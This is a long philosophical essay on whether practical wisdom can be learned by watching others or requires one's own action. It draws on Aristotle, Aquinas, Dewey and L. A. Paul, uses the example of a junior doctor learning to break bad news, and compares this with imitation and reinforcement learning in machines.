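# Does practical wisdom require having acted oneself, or can it be learned by watching others?

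## What separates acting from watching someone act?

Practical wisdom, or prudence (*phronesis* in Greek, *prudentia* in Latin), is the settled ability to deliberate, judge and act well in particular cases. General rules do not settle what to do in each case. "Be honest and be kind" is good advice for a doctor with a dying patient, but the doctor must still decide what to say first. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle limited prudence to human matters that people can deliberate about. He thought the young lack it because particulars become familiar only with experience, which takes time. In *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), the thirteenth-century theologian Aquinas wrote that experience reduces an endless variety of cases to a finite number that usually occur, and that knowing those is enough for prudence.

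Experience in this sense is familiarity with particular cases of action, but those cases may not have to be one's own. People also learn about situations by watching others, hearing them explain what they did, and reading. If that is enough, a careful observer could become prudent without having done much. If it is not, we need to know what acting supplies that no amount of watching does. Philosophers have argued about this question, psychologists have run experiments on it, and engineers face it whenever they train a machine to copy someone.

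Suppose a junior doctor has to learn to tell families bad news. Doctors often have this conversation for the first time as students or in their first year of work, with a patient they have known for a few days. But this doctor first spends three months watching a senior colleague do it. She hears how he begins and sees how the families react. Then one evening, while he is away, a scan shows bad news and she has to tell the family on her own.

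Four things are different that evening. The first is that she chooses the act herself. While the senior was talking, she could ask herself what she would say next, but he chose what to say.

She also faces situations that her own choices create. The senior always begins by asking what the family already knows, so every conversation she has watched began that way. If she begins with the scan result and the patient's daughter walks out, she is in a situation she has never watched the senior handle.

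She can see the outcome, at least in part: whether the family took in what she told them, and whether they could decide anything afterwards. And she bears the cost. If it goes badly, the complaint carries her name. Some of the cost arrives even when it goes well. In Brazil, de Lima, Bruno and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking bad news in neurology*, surveyed 109 neurology trainees and recently certified neurologists, and 83 percent reported some bad feeling when they delivered bad news, most often sadness. (A colleague by the wall may feel sad too. The questionnaire did not cover onlookers.)

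### How the four come apart

Any of the four can be missing while others are present, so it is a mistake to lump them together, as people usually do when they talk about learning from one's own experience.

An onlooker can see outcomes that the person who acted misses. If a junior doctor watches a senior talk to a family, and is on the ward the next morning when the family comes back with the same questions, she knows better than he does how the conversation went. He may never find out. Many hospital doctors work in blocks of a week or two and then hand their patients over for good. *Exploring current physicians' failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians* (Bowen, Chiovaro and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 38 physicians at two American teaching hospitals about 618 patients they had taken over from a colleague. The two doctors had communicated after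 the handover in about 17 percent of cases. The new doctor had changed the diagnosis or treatment plan in 169 cases, and in 119 of those the two had not communicated about it. The interviews took place about four days after the handover, so some feedback may have come later, and a curious doctor can look up the chart. Still, the original decisions were clearly the first doctor's own, and it was mostly someone else who learned from them.

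A person can also choose an act without bearing much of its consequences. When a police officer in the United States loses a civil rights lawsuit, the officer almost never pays the damages, which fall to the city or county and so to its taxpayers. Yet the officer chose the act, was there for what followed and knows how the case ended. Officers can still lose their jobs or have trouble sleeping, so few actors bear no consequences at all, but their share can be very small.

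*Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning* (Kang, Moisa and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that separates the four more finely than ordinary life does. Volunteers repeatedly chose between two abstract pictures, one of which was more likely to pay out. Before each choice, they saw which picture another person, the demonstrator, had picked from the same pair. Their own choices determined their payoff, but the screen scrambled each result, and they learned what they had earned only when the experiment was over. So they had a stake in choosing well but could not learn from their own outcomes. Their choices also had no effect on the rounds that followed, whereas a bad opening leaves the junior with a harder conversation.

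### What an onlooker can receive

Watchers also differ in how much they see, and some see only the act. In some rounds Kang and colleagues showed volunteers only what the demonstrator picked, and in others they showed the result as well. One demonstrator made the better choice at least 70 percent of the time, and the other was right half the time, no better than chance. Volunteers did better after watching the good demonstrator, and the demonstrator's quality mattered more when they could not see results. This is as one would expect, because an observer who sees only acts has to trust the actor's competence, but can learn even from an incompetent actor if the results are visible too. A junior who sits in with a poor communicator and never meets the families again will pick up his habits without any sign that they are bad.

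Seeing someone else rewarded or punished changes what people do, even when they receive no reward or punishment themselves. *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of how people come to find things rewarding, describes a study in which the psychologist Albert Bandura and colleagues showed children a film of someone attacking a doll. Some children then saw the attacker rewarded, and others saw the attacker punished. Compared with children who had watched no film, those who saw the reward were more likely to attack the doll themselves, and those who saw the punishment were less likely.

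Knowing the outcomes also lets a learner copy in a different way. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* explains that researchers on teaching distinguish imitation, where the learner reproduces the sequence of actions, from emulation, where the learner looks at the result and tries to reach it. The junior can pick up the senior's phrases by imitation, but when she emulates the senior, she tries to help the family leave the room understanding what is wrong, and finds her own phrases for doing so. She can't do that if she never learns which conversations worked.

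Someone watching may also miss the reasons for what the other person does. In the corridor, the senior may explain that he stopped talking because the patient's wife had stopped listening. To the junior, it could have looked like a pause for breath. He can also tell her about the opening he considered and dropped, which she could not have seen. He may be wrong about his own reasons, but she can judge the next case better with them than without them.

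Last, someone else can correct her attempt. This is learning from another person, but it requires her to act first, so it is neither purely doing nor purely watching. Acting does not guarantee correction, either. In the survey by de Lima and colleagues, 98 percent had faced real conversations of this kind at least twice during residency, but 61 percent had never received feedback on how they handled them. Still, 84 percent felt capable. Perhaps they were, but the survey did not measure performance and reached only about 11 percent of the eligible trainees. De Lima and colleagues also say, based on earlier research rather than their own data, that watching experienced doctors works only if someone structures it and gives feedback.

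### The same distinctions in machine learning

Machine learning has terms for most of these arrangements that specify what the learner receives. The senior doctor is the *expert*, the person or system whose conduct the learner copies. A *demonstration* is a record of the situations the expert met and what the expert did in each. The learner ends up with a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents.

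*Behavior cloning* is the simplest way to do this. A program uses the demonstrations to adjust the policy until its actions differ as little as possible, on average, from the expert's. Programs learn to label photographs in a similar way, from examples people have labeled. According to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the method assumes that the expert acted optimally and that the right action in each situation can be read from the record. A junior who only memorized which words the senior used at which moments would be cloning him, without practicing or being told how any of it turned out.

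In *interactive imitation*, the learner acts, and the expert then supplies the right action for the situations the learner reached. The junior leads the conversation, the daughter walks out, and the senior later tells the junior what he would have said at that moment. In *reinforcement learning*, the learner acts and receives a score for the results, but nobody supplies the right answer. It changes its policy to score higher, as if the junior had led the conversation alone and received only a number from a satisfaction form. In a variant called offline reinforcement learning, the learner takes no new actions and learns from logged actions and their outcomes, like an onlooker who sees results.

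*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, covers all of these. The weakness it identifies in behavior cloning is the same one the junior had. A small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can bring the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers.

| Method | Who chose the acts | Whose choices led to the situations | What the learner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
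| Behavior cloning | The expert | The expert's | The expert's act |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Whoever produced the log | Theirs | The act and its score |
| Interactive imitation | The learner | The learner's | The expert's answer for that situation |
| Reinforcement learning | The learner | The learner's | A score |

The table has no column for whether the learner bears the consequences of its actions, because none of these methods depends on that. A low score changes the policy, but whether it is also bad for the machine is a separate and harder question.

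Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by both copying and scored practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. With text, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), a theoretical paper on imitation, treats this as a case of behavior cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the expert's act. In post-training, developers may add further examples to copy, and they also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and earns a reward for those that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, for those that are correct.

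A model trained on text alone clones the behavior of writers. A doctor's memoir directly records how the doctor writes, but it only describes the doctor's conversation with a patient's family, often including the outcome and the doctor's reasons. The model is therefore an unusual kind of observer, with direct records of how people write but only descriptions of nearly everything else they do.

### Two forms of the question

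The strong version of the claim is that nobody can be prudent without having acted themselves. The weak version is that acting helps people become prudent sooner or more fully than only watching does.

Aquinas divides the work of prudence into three acts: taking counsel, judging what one has found, and commanding, which means applying the judgment to action. The junior by the wall can take counsel and judge in silence, but she cannot command, since it is not her conversation. So nobody fully exercises prudence without acting. This does not establish the strong form, because it does not show that she must have acted before in order to have prudence. Perhaps three months of watching prepared her so well that the first conversation she handles alone is already a prudent one.

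The strong form would be refuted by one clear case of a learner who has only watched, and who then acts well from the first attempt across varied cases, including those created by the learner's own mistakes. Clean cases are hard to find among people because every adult has acted. The junior has never told a family that someone is dying, but she has ended a relationship and owned up to a broken window. Studies of people can therefore mostly test whether prudence in one field requires having acted in that field. Studying a learner that has never acted at all requires looking to machines.

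A defender of the strong form needs to argue that acting provides something an onlooker cannot get, however long they watch. Examples of onlookers who did badly are not enough, since they may have watched too little. The argument should also specify what onlookers lack. For example, someone could think that prudence requires having suffered the consequences of a mistake, but that it matters little who chose the act.

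The weak form is easier to support, but also easier to support with poor evidence. If juniors who have led ten conversations do better than juniors who have watched ten, that may be only because someone gave the first group feedback. A fairer test would pair each onlooker with an actor and show the onlooker everything the actor met, including the outcomes. If the actor's advantage disappears, it came from information that better-arranged watching could have supplied. If the advantage remains, it must come from choosing, from bearing the consequences, or from facing situations that grew out of one's own mistakes.

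## Did Aristotle and Aquinas require that the experience be one's own?

Aristotle and Aquinas both held that prudence takes experience, so defenders of the strong form are likely to cite them. Most of what they wrote about experience, though, also applies to a good onlooker. They did think that people have to act for themselves, but mainly because nobody is prudent without wanting the right things, and people come to want the right things by acting. Aquinas also thought that prudence takes practice in commanding, which an onlooker does not get.

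### What Aristotle counted as experience

Early in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle warns that young people will get little from lectures on political science, which for him included ethics. He says they lack experience of "the actions in life," which ethical arguments start from and are about. The Greek phrase does not specify whose actions these are (printed beside her translation in Jimenez 2019, *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*). A girl who grows up in her parents' shop, watching them give credit and get cheated, has experience of many such actions before she has done any of them herself.

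In Book VI, Aristotle says that practical wisdom has to recognize particulars. In his example, a man who knows that light meat is wholesome but not which meats are light will not make anyone healthy. A man who knows only that chicken is wholesome will probably do better. The second man may have learned this from his mother or by watching a neighbor recover on chicken, without having nursed anyone himself. When Jimenez explains what the first man lacks, she describes someone who has never seen light meat.

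Aristotle also says in the *Posterior Analytics* that perception leads to memory, and that many memories of the same thing make one experience. People can gain experience this way by watching as well as by acting. His example in the *Prior Analytics* is astronomy, where experience supplies the starting points of the science, and astronomers only observe the stars. Jimenez cites both passages and argues that he uses the word "experience" in the same way in his ethics. If she is right, the definition of experience does not require that it be of one's own acts. Perhaps ethics needs a kind of experience that people can get only by acting, but that would take a separate argument.

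One remark in Book VI could start an argument that the experience must be one's own. Aristotle says that young people can use the right language about subjects that rest on experience, but they have no conviction. In Book VII he adds that people who have just begun a science can string its phrases together but don't know it yet, because it has to become part of them. On her first day, the junior doctor could have recited the rule about asking what the family already knows, but she probably would not have believed it as the senior does. But Aristotle thinks beginners lack time, and he says that a boy cannot be a physicist for the same reason. Three months of watching by the wall may give her a fair amount of conviction.

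Aristotle also tells his readers to listen to experienced and older people even when they offer no proof, because experience has given them an eye to see correctly. Elsewhere he quotes the poet Hesiod, who ranks the man who knows everything for himself first, calls the man who takes good advice good too, and calls the man who does neither useless. Advice clearly helps, but a listener who has to take it on trust does not yet have the ability to see correctly for herself.

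Aristotle gives the least support to learning by watching in a short chapter on what he calls understanding, the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about practical matters. He says that practical wisdom is for determining what to do, whereas understanding only judges, and that understanding is neither having practical wisdom nor acquiring it. When the junior correctly thinks that the senior has waited too long to say "cancer," she shows understanding. This does not prove that she is learning nothing, since Aristotle is distinguishing two terms here, and in the next chapter he notes that people tend to credit the same individuals with both. But he evidently thought that judging other people's decisions well was different from making good decisions.

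The line that people usually quote for learning by doing comes from Book II of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. People become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and in the same way they become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones. No onlooker becomes a builder. However, Aristotle is explaining the virtues of character here. He opens the chapter by separating them from the intellectual virtues, which he says come mostly from teaching and therefore need experience and time, and prudence is an intellectual virtue. So the sentence about builders explains how the junior becomes brave or patient, and does not tell us how she learns what families usually ask. (Nor did he think practice enough by itself. Playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones, which is why there are teachers.)

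### Two kinds of soldier

All this assumes that experience and habituation are different, and scholars disagree about whether they are. Jimenez argues that good habits give people the right ends and let them see why noble acts are worth choosing, while experience helps them recognize those ends in a concrete situation and find a way to reach them.

Part of her evidence is the passage about young listeners, where Aristotle complains that the young lack experience and, *further*, that they follow their passions. He typically uses the Greek phrase for "further" to raise a new point. The two faults also relate differently to age, since everyone who is young lacks experience, but some people still live by their passions at sixty.

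Her best evidence is Aristotle's comparison of professional soldiers with citizens who fight for their city. The professionals know that many alarms in war are false, so they stay calm when others panic. They are so skilled with weapons that they fight like armed men against unarmed ones. But when they are outnumbered and badly equipped, they are the first to run. The citizens know much less about fighting, yet they stay at their posts and die. Aristotle says the professionals fear death more than disgrace. In the *Eudemian Ethics* he compares them with people who can climb masts, who are confident because they know how to deal with the danger, not because they know what is frightening.

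Neither group is a model of courage. Aristotle attributes the citizens' steadiness to a sense of shame and lists it, too, among the conditions that merely resemble courage. But the comparison does show that a person can have either good habits or a great deal of experience without having both.

The professionals in Aristotle's comparison had fought themselves, so it does not show that experience can be second-hand. They decided how to fight, met the situations that followed, saw who won and risked their lives. These are all four parts of acting, and they still ran. So Aristotle did not think that having acted was enough. It also mattered what people had practiced and what they cared about, and these men had gone into danger assuming they were stronger. To find out whether someone could get the professionals' experience by watching, we would need a third kind of soldier, perhaps a drummer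 who had stood through twenty battles and never fought. Aristotle doesn't include one, although the Greek verb he uses for the professionals' acquaintance with empty alarms is a compound of the verb "to see."

Jimenez criticizes Iakovos Vasiliou and Jessica Moss, who think that habituation supplies what she attributes to experience. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that experienced people know *that* something is so but not why. In the *Ethics*, he says that a student with a good upbringing has "the that," or can easily get it, and does not need the why as well. Vasiliou concludes from these passages that experience of the actions in life gives a person "the that" in ethics, and he treats this experience as part of a good upbringing. Moss, as Jimenez describes her view, takes practical experience to consist mainly of feeling pleasure and pain at particular things, and so equates it with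 habituation. On that view, a learner might come to see generosity as good by enjoying generous acts.

If Vasiliou and Moss are right, the junior gets much less from her three months. Habits come from one's own acts, so if experience is habituation, it must too. On Jimenez's reading, she may get much of what she needs without saying a word.

Jimenez's argument about soldiers is the more convincing one. Professional soldiers lack good habits but know a lot about war, so it is hard to see how all practical knowledge could come from good habits. Vasiliou could answer that spotting a false alarm is a technical skill, like carpentry, and not the experience of life that ethics needs. This answer has some support, because Aristotle says that these soldiers know only their resources for dealing with danger. But he also explained practical wisdom with an example about chicken, so he did not separate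 it sharply from technical knowledge. Jimenez does not deny that habituation teaches people something. She thinks that the two processes usually happen together, which is one reason it is hard to tell from ordinary lives which one people learned from.

### What Aquinas thought people could learn from others

Aquinas wrote more than Aristotle about learning prudence from other people. In *Of Each Quasi-integral Part Of Prudence*, a question of the *Summa* on what prudence needs to work well, he counts docility, or readiness to be taught, as a part of prudence. He argues that people need others to teach them, especially older people who have reached a sound understanding of ends, because the situations in which people act vary endlessly. No one can consider them all, and considering even some of them takes a long time. He cites Aristotle's advice to listen to experienced people, and adds that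 even the learned should be docile in some respects. He says learners have to apply themselves carefully, often and respectfully, and avoid laziness and pride.

In the next article, Aquinas says clearly that people can reach a right estimate of what to do either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from someone else. Docility disposes them to learn it, and what he calls shrewdness disposes them to discover it quickly. But he also notes that people sometimes have to act without warning, and then they have nobody to ask, just as the junior can't phone the senior when the patient's daughter walks out.

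Aquinas, like Aristotle, thinks that experience results from many memories. He advises anyone who wants to remember something to attach it to an unusual image, put it in order with other things, care about it and go over it often. The junior could do all of this with what she has watched.

Aquinas also argues that prudence comes from teaching and experience, not from nature. He says people know the most general principles naturally but discover the more specific ones by experience or learn them through teaching, so here at least he treats the two as alternatives. In his view, people cannot know the means to an end by nature, because the right means vary too much with the people and the business involved.

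Athanassoulis (2022) gives a reason to think Aquinas was too hopeful about teachers. *The Phronimos as a moral exemplar* argues that learners cannot see what a practically wise person sees, because seeing it takes the virtue they lack. A learner with no sense of generosity who is told that one gift was extravagant rather than generous cannot use this to judge the next gift. Chess masters are hard to learn from for a similar reason, since they go straight to the relevant moves without working through the others. Learners also face different problems from those of a wise person. A habitual liar who wants to reform may need to avoid certain temptations and make amends, and an honest person has no occasion to show how to do either.

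This is a good reason to doubt that watching the wise is enough. It is a weaker reason to think that acting would help, because someone with no sense of generosity could give money away for years and keep getting it wrong. Athanassoulis recommends keeping the wise person as an inspiration and taking practical guidance from people who fall a little short of virtue, which is still learning from others. The junior, for example, might learn more from a colleague two years ahead of her than from the senior.

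One of Aquinas's remarks about experience counts directly against the view that watching others is enough for prudence. In discussing whether people can lose prudence by forgetting, he answers the objection that experience consists of memories, so forgetting should destroy it. He replies that the experience prudence requires comes "not from memory alone, but also from the practice of commanding aright." The translators added "also," and the Latin contrasts memory alone with the practice of commanding. On either wording, a person who has only watched lacks part of the experience prudence requires.

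The remark is a single sentence in a reply about forgetting, and Aquinas does not say how much practice he means. But it fits what he says elsewhere. In *Whether prudence is in all who have grace?*, an article from the same part of the *Summa*, he writes that acquired prudence comes from the exercise of acts and so takes experience and time. He also calls command the chief of prudence's three acts because it comes closest to action. He supports this by comparing prudence with crafts. A potter who spoils a bowl on purpose is a better potter than one who spoils it by accident, because the first one's judgment was sound. In prudence the deliberate error is worse, because people who see what they should do and choose to do something else have failed at the main part of it.

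Aquinas lists eight parts of prudence. Five concern knowledge, and docility is one of them, along with memory, reasoning, understanding and shrewdness. The other three, foresight, circumspection and caution, belong to commanding well. So the junior gets knowledge from the senior but still has to apply it.

But the practice does not have to happen at the bedside. Aquinas says that prudence lets people command others as well as themselves. A head of department who tells a nervous colleague to sit down before she speaks is practicing command, even though the colleague will break the news.

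### The argument through desire

Suppose Aquinas had never written the sentence about commanding. There would still be an argument that prudence takes acts of one's own, which we can assemble from claims that he and Aristotle make in different places:

1. Nobody is prudent without rightly ordered desire.
2. People acquire rightly ordered desire only through their own acts.
3. So nobody acquires prudence without having acted, even if everything they know about particular cases came from other people.

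Aquinas gives two reasons for the first premise. Practical reasoning starts from ends, and people estimate ends correctly only when their desires are in order. Prudence also has to command the right action, and it does not do so while a person's desires pull the other way. Aristotle similarly argues that wickedness makes people mistaken about the starting points of action, so no one can be practically wise without being good.

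Suppose a tired doctor has told a family that the treatment failed, and they have gone quiet. She knows that silence often means people have stopped taking anything in. But she badly wants to go home, so she takes it as a sign that they have understood and ends the conversation. More knowledge about silence would not have helped her much. Aristotle observed that pleasure and pain distort judgments about what to do, though not beliefs about the angles of a triangle.

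One objection is that bad people are often very good at working out what to do. Aristotle calls this ability cleverness, and Aquinas says we can call a robber prudent only because what he has resembles real prudence. The first premise is partly a matter of definition, because they don't count what bad people have as practical wisdom. But the claim that desire distorts judgment is about how people work, and it could be false.

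A bigger problem for the argument is that it covers only prudence about life as a whole, while Aquinas also recognizes a prudence that is real but imperfect. This prudence aims at the good end of some particular business, such as trade or sailing, and good and wicked people can both have it. A doctor who is selfish at home, for example, may be excellent at breaking bad news. If that is all we want the junior to learn, the first premise does not apply to her, and the argument does not show that she can't learn it by watching.

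On the second premise, Aristotle says that no one has even a prospect of becoming good without doing just and temperate acts. He says people who theorize instead of acting are like patients who listen attentively to their doctor but do nothing they were told. He also considers the objection that people can't become just by doing just acts, because anyone who does them would seem to be just already. He replies that a person can do a just act without doing it as a just person would, in the same way that a pupil can write a correct sentence by luck or because someone suggested it. To act as the just do, people have to know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character. They acquire the last two by doing just acts often.

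The earliest acts therefore need not be the learner's own idea. A father may make his son share a cake, and the boy may resent it, but he must do the sharing himself. Some virtues also require real risk, because people become brave by acting in danger and getting used to feeling fear or confidence there. Of the four things that an actor has and an onlooker may lack, habituation depends chiefly on doing the act and sometimes on bearing the risk. Seeing how things turned out is very useful for experience but hardly figures in Aristotle's account of habit.

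Watching can also change what someone wants, but it may not make the desire steady enough to last through a long shift. Athanassoulis draws on Aristotle's discussion of emulation in the *Rhetoric*. Emulation is the pain people feel when they see that someone else has a good thing that they lack and could have. Envious people want to take it away, while people who feel emulation want to become fit to have it too, and the highest object of emulation is virtue. The junior sees the senior stay an extra half hour with a widow, and wishes she were like that. She now wants something better than she did before, though she has not done anything yet. However, people feel emulation only if they already care about what is good, which Aristotle thought depended on early habits, and the feeling pushes them to act.

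Natural temperament is a harder case. Both philosophers accept that some people have good inclinations from birth, and Aquinas adds that such people naturally judge rightly about the corresponding ends. Suppose the junior was born kind and has learned her cases from the senior. She has the right ends by nature and has been taught the means, so it is not obvious which acts of her own she still needs. Aristotle compares natural virtue without reason to a strong body without sight, which falls heavily when it stumbles. But the junior has reason, and Aristotle goes on to say, without mentioning practice, that natural virtue becomes virtue in the strict sense once a person acquires reason.

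His best reply comes from his discussion of whether a person can have some virtues without others, where he says that nobody is equally well equipped by nature for all of them. Someone born kind may also be born timid. A kind and timid doctor tells a family that the scan "showed some changes," and they go home thinking that the patient will recover. To be prudent, she also needs courage, and on Aristotle's account she can get it only by doing things that frighten her. With this reply, the second premise holds for nearly everyone. But the reply depends on what people happen to be like, so it does not rule out someone lucky enough to be born with every good inclination.

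Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the acts do not have to be in the same field. The citizen soldiers had good habits before they had much experience of war. The junior may have learned honesty by owning up to the broken window and patience by looking after a younger brother, and she would bring both to her first conversation with a family. The argument therefore implies that someone who had never done anything could not have acquired prudence, but not that the junior must have led such conversations before she can lead one prudently. A defender of that stronger conclusion has to rely on Aquinas's remark about practice in commanding, and Aquinas does not say how similar the practice has to be.

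### Prudence that God gives

Aquinas allows one exception, which is the prudence that God infuses with grace. He says young people cannot have the prudence that people acquire through acts, but baptized children have the infused kind as a disposition even before they can reason. Once they can reason, they can exercise it in whatever is necessary for salvation, and practice then strengthens it.

Aquinas thinks that grace brings enough diligence for salvation, but that not everyone who has grace also has the fuller ability to manage human affairs for themselves and others. Many still depend on advice, though he thinks they can at least recognize that they need it and tell good advice from bad.

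The exception matters even to readers who do not believe in infused virtues. If a child who has never acted could have prudence, then having acted is how people ordinarily acquire prudence, not part of what prudence is. The strong form is then a claim about causes, and a different cause can sometimes produce the same effect. Someone who thinks that very thorough watching could produce prudence disagrees with Aquinas about how people acquire it, but not about what it is.

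## Is there something that only undergoing an experience can teach?

Aquinas also wrote about how Christ learned by suffering, even though he had nothing left to find out. The Letter to the Hebrews says that Christ, although he was the Son of God, "learned obedience by the things which he suffered." In the lecture of his commentary that Aquinas.cc titles *Christ learned obedience*, Aquinas raises the objection that only the ignorant can learn. He believed that Christ had complete knowledge, as God from all eternity and as a man from the moment of his conception.

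Aquinas replies that there are two kinds of knowledge. One is simple recognition, and Christ could not gain any more of that. The other is knowledge by experience, which Christ gained by obeying in the hardest matters, up to his death on the cross. Aquinas says Christ learned how difficult it is to obey.

Readers who do not share the theology can treat this as a thought experiment about someone who knows every fact about obeying but has never had to obey. This is useful because experience usually brings new facts, which makes it hard to tell whether experience also brings anything else.

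It is hard to tell from Aquinas what such a person gains. "How difficult it is" sounds like one more fact, and Christ already knew the facts. A related problem arises in the *Summa Theologica*, where Aquinas uses the same verse as evidence that Christ acquired *scientia*, a general understanding of things through their causes. *Christ's Acquired Knowledge According to Thomas Aquinas* (2015) points out that it is unclear what new *scientia* Christ gained by suffering, especially since Aquinas also says that Christ had all of it by the age of thirty.

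His remark on an earlier verse is more helpful. Hebrews 4:15 says that Christ can have compassion on human weakness because he faced temptation as people do. In *Great high priest*, also on Aquinas.cc, Aquinas explains that "can" means more than bare ability here. Christ is ready to help, because he knows by experience the misery that, as God, he had always known by simple knowledge. So the experience told him nothing new about misery, but it made him readier to do something about it. Aquinas adds that without temptations Christ would not have experienced them, and so would not have had compassion. (He did not have to give in to them. Aquinas thinks that if he had sinned, he would have needed help himself.)

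Readiness matters to prudence because, on Aquinas's account, prudence has to command the right act as well as judge what it is. But he also mentions a benefit of experience that involves information. He says that people who have never obeyed in difficult matters believe obeying is very easy, and he concludes that a person who has not learned to obey does not know how to command well. Their belief is a factual mistake, and someone could tell them so.

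### A nurse and a commander

Imagine a hospice nurse who has never lost anyone close to her but has looked after several hundred dying people and their families over eleven years. She knows that the son who keeps asking about parking is really worried about something else. She has often had to decide what to say to such people, and has seen how they took it.

Imagine also a commander who runs a campaign from a distant headquarters. He gives the orders, reads the reports and deals with whatever situations his orders create, but he is in no danger, he knows nobody in the field, and his career is safe whatever happens. He rose through staff posts and has never had to carry out a hard order himself.

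Both have acted a great deal in their own fields, so if they lack something, it is probably not because they have only watched others work.

Aquinas's remark about obedience fits the commander well. Suppose he orders a battalion to march thirty kilometers overnight and take a bridge at dawn, which looks easy on the map. More practice in commanding may not correct him, because he lacks practice in obeying. A sergeant could tell him what such a march does to people, but he has no reason to ask, since he doesn't suspect that he is wrong. Experience has a real advantage here because it can correct mistakes that people don't know they are making. Still, he could also learn of his mistake from a report that half the battalion arrived late, if he reads it and doesn't just blame the battalion.

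Aquinas's remark about compassion fits the nurse less well. Losing someone might make her readier to help, but eleven years of helping may already have made her readier than most people who have grieved. Suffering also doesn't reliably make people more compassionate. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war may leave some people kinder and others more callous. A nurse who got through her husband's death by working double shifts may have little patience with a widower who can't get out of bed.

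### Dewey on doing and undergoing

The American philosopher John Dewey thought that suffering teaches people nothing unless they can connect it with something they did. In *Experience and Thinking*, the eleventh chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916, Standard Ebooks), he says that experience has an active side, trying, in which we do something to a thing, and a passive side, undergoing, in which it then does something to us. A child who sticks a finger into a flame has an experience, in his sense, only if the child connects the movement with the pain. Otherwise the burn is just a physical change, like the burning of a piece of wood.

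Dewey argues that we learn in order to foresee what will happen and adjust to it, which we can do by connecting our actions with what we enjoy or suffer as a result. Pains that we can't connect with anything we did are accidents, and he says they don't give us this foresight. He criticizes schools for treating pupils as spectators who can grasp connections simply by paying attention. A boy notices the pull of a kite string because he is using it to fly the kite. Pupils who only hear about things tend to mistake words for ideas, much like Aristotle's beginners in science.

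If Dewey is right, learners have to act and then feel the results. They don't have to be in pain, because what they undergo can be pleasant. (Whether a machine can undergo anything is another matter.)

But his claim about accidents is too strong. A child bitten by a dog for no reason learns something about dogs. His claim about spectators also seems too strong, since a girl who sees her brother burn his finger can connect the flame with his scream without touching anything.

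Dewey answers much of this himself later in the chapter. Writing during the First World War, he compares a commanding general with someone in a neutral country who follows the news. The general draws an uncertain conclusion from the information he has and acts on it, and the consequences test whether he was right. The onlooker's guesses can't affect the campaign, but if he is really thinking, he will predict certain moves, check whether they happen, and change some of his own later actions accordingly. Dewey says his account of thinking applies to this person in form, though not in content. An onlooker who makes no such predictions may still say "I told you so," but Dewey thinks this is mostly coincidence and self-deception.

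The junior doctor by the wall could apply this advice. Before the senior doctor speaks, she can commit to a guess about how the patient's wife will react. If she guesses wrong, she finds out and can guess differently with the next family.

Onlookers also have to care what happens. According to Dewey, someone wholly indifferent to an outcome does not think about it at all. A general or a common soldier has an urgent reason to think about the war. Neutrals need imagination to care about it, but people take sides so readily that this is rarely a problem. But caring can also distort thinking. A general who lets his hopes affect how he reads the situation will miscalculate, and Dewey says that keeping those hopes out is extremely hard.

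The commander at headquarters therefore meets most of Dewey's conditions. He tries things, finds out what came of them, and cares about the outcome because he wants to win. But he learns only about the results he follows. If he studies the ground his troops gain and skips the casualty lists, he may become very good at taking hills but remain a poor judge of whether a hill was worth taking. Sharing the danger would probably make him think about casualties, but so might a weekly visit to the field hospital, which is less likely to frighten him into a bad decision.

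Dewey's account fits the nurse's case less well. Suppose her mother dies of a stroke. Nothing the nurse did led to it, so by Dewey's standard the death is an accident from which she learns nothing she can use. Yet most of us would expect her to understand something about her patients' families that she hadn't before.

### What it is like to lose someone

The philosopher L. A. Paul has an account of what that might be. She presented it in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) and summarized it in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019). The argument has three steps:

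1. If an experience is of a kind that is new to someone, she can't know what it is like until she has it.
2. Once she has had it, she can imagine and simulate situations that involve it, which she could not do accurately before.
3. What she discovers in this way may change what she cares about.

Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes both what a person knows and what they care about. Her simplest example of the change in knowledge is color. If you try to describe the sky to someone who has never seen color, you can't use color words, and metaphors help only people who have already had the right sort of experience. She thinks being in love and becoming a parent are similar, because they blend sensation with belief and desire in a way that a plain description does not capture.

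Paul is mainly interested in decisions. People often decide whether to have a child by asking what life as a parent would be like, and she argues that they can't know this beforehand. But the second step also matters for prudence. A nurse who can accurately imagine a widow's next month is more likely to say something useful to her.

This argument requires a person to undergo an experience, but not to act. Paul notes that people do not choose all of their transformative experiences, and losing a husband or wife is a good candidate for an unchosen one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes the end of a decades-long relationship as "wildly transformative," especially for people whose sense of self revolves around the other person. On this view, the nurse has not learned what such a loss is like, despite being close by for years.

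One reply is that people can tell each other what an experience is like, though philosophers disagree about how far this works. Faulkner (2022), in *Communicating your point of view*, tries to explain why people doubt that reading someone's birth story could tell them what giving birth is like. But Cath, in *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony*, points out that people read books such as *What It Is Like to Go to War*, apparently hoping to learn about experiences they have not had. In a later book, *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024), Cath traces the disagreement to two plausible claims. One is that knowing what an experience is like requires having had it. The other is that it requires knowing an answer to the question "What is it like?"

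The nurse can learn about widowhood from widowers, who have told her that evenings are worse than mornings and that they still buy two chops. She may not know what those evenings are like in the way a widower does, but she knows enough to suggest that his sister phone him at seven in the evening.

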